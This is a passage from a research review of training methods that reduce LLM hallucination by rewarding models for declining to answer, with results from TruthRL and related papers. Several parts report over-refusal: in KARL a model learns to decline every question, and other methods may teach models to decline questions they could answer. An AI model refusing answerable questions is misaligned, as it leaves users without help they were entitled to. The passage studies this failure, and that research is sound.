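TruthRL cut wrong answers by 33 percentage points in Llama and 49 in Qwen compared with prompting alone. Accuracy fell by only about one point in Llama and about four in Qwen. Compared with reinforcement learning that gives no credit for declining to answer, TruthRL lowered accuracy by 6 points in Llama and 10 in Qwen. When the TruthRL models answered, they were wrong about 40% of the time, which is consistent with a reward that favours answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. The paper's headline result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from a test in which the model could also read retrieved documents.

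*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) tested whether changing the reward for declining makes a model more or less cautious, using separate TruthRL training runs. When declining earned the same reward as a wrong answer (−1), the models answered almost everything. They declined far more often when the reward for declining was −0.9, and rewards of −0.75, −0.5 or 0 made little further difference. To maximize its expected reward, a model trained with −0.9 should decline only when its chance of being right is below 5%. The formula for A may explain the jump. In a group containing only wrong answers and refusals, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between their rewards, so a gap of 0.1 has the same effect as a gap of 1.

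Evidence conflicts on how well rewards and penalties control when a model declines to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the reward for declining gives direct and effective control over the balance between accuracy and hallucination. *KARL* (2026), however, describes a failure in which a model learns early in training that declining avoids penalties, and ends up declining every question. Even when the penalty works as intended, each penalty value gives only one balance between accuracy and coverage, the share of questions the model answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) therefore trains models to work with a stated confidence target.

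Adding refusals to SFT data gives even less control over how often a model declines in some settings. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tested models that search for information before answering. The model declined only 11 to 13% of questions, whether 10, 20 or 30% of the training examples were refusals.

Long responses need a different reward because one response can contain both true and false claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a point only if a check against retrieved documents finds the whole response correct. In Qwen3 models, this reduced hallucinations in open-ended writing by 39.3% and wrong answers on the factual test PopQA by 44.4%, without harming mathematics, coding or instruction following. However, a fall in wrong answers may come largely from more refusals. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) similarly criticises claim-by-claim checks because they cover only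 what a response says, not what a full answer should contain. It adds a reward for covering the key points of each question.

### Which errors the methods can reach

None of these methods can supply a fact the model never stored, except by teaching it during fine-tuning. Rewards and training data that favour declining to answer can stop the model from guessing, and this accounts for most of the large falls in error rates. Self-distillation, partial freezing and early stopping prevent a different error, the loss of facts the model used to recall.

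Remedies are weaker for facts that a model stores but fails to recall. In the TruthRL experiments, reinforcement learning that gave no credit for declining to answer raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points, but some of that gain may come from lucky guesses on questions the model had previously declined. Refusal training could make these facts harder to obtain. Recall Rewrite removes a claim if the base model cannot recall it from a few questions, whether or not the weights hold the fact. The model may then learn to decline questions that it could have answered after thinking or if they were worded differently.

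Confident errors on facts that a model usually gets right are the hardest to fix. Reward-based training discourages refusals on such questions, because most of the sampled answers are correct. Self-distillation preserves the earlier model's answers, including any that were already wrong under certain prompts. Contrastive decoding can help only if the prompt contains a word that points to the right answer and the model gives that word too little weight. For example, Mistral-7B wrongly places the Java Trench in the Pacific after a change of instructions. The prompt already contains the trench's name, and it is unclear which word the method should strengthen.
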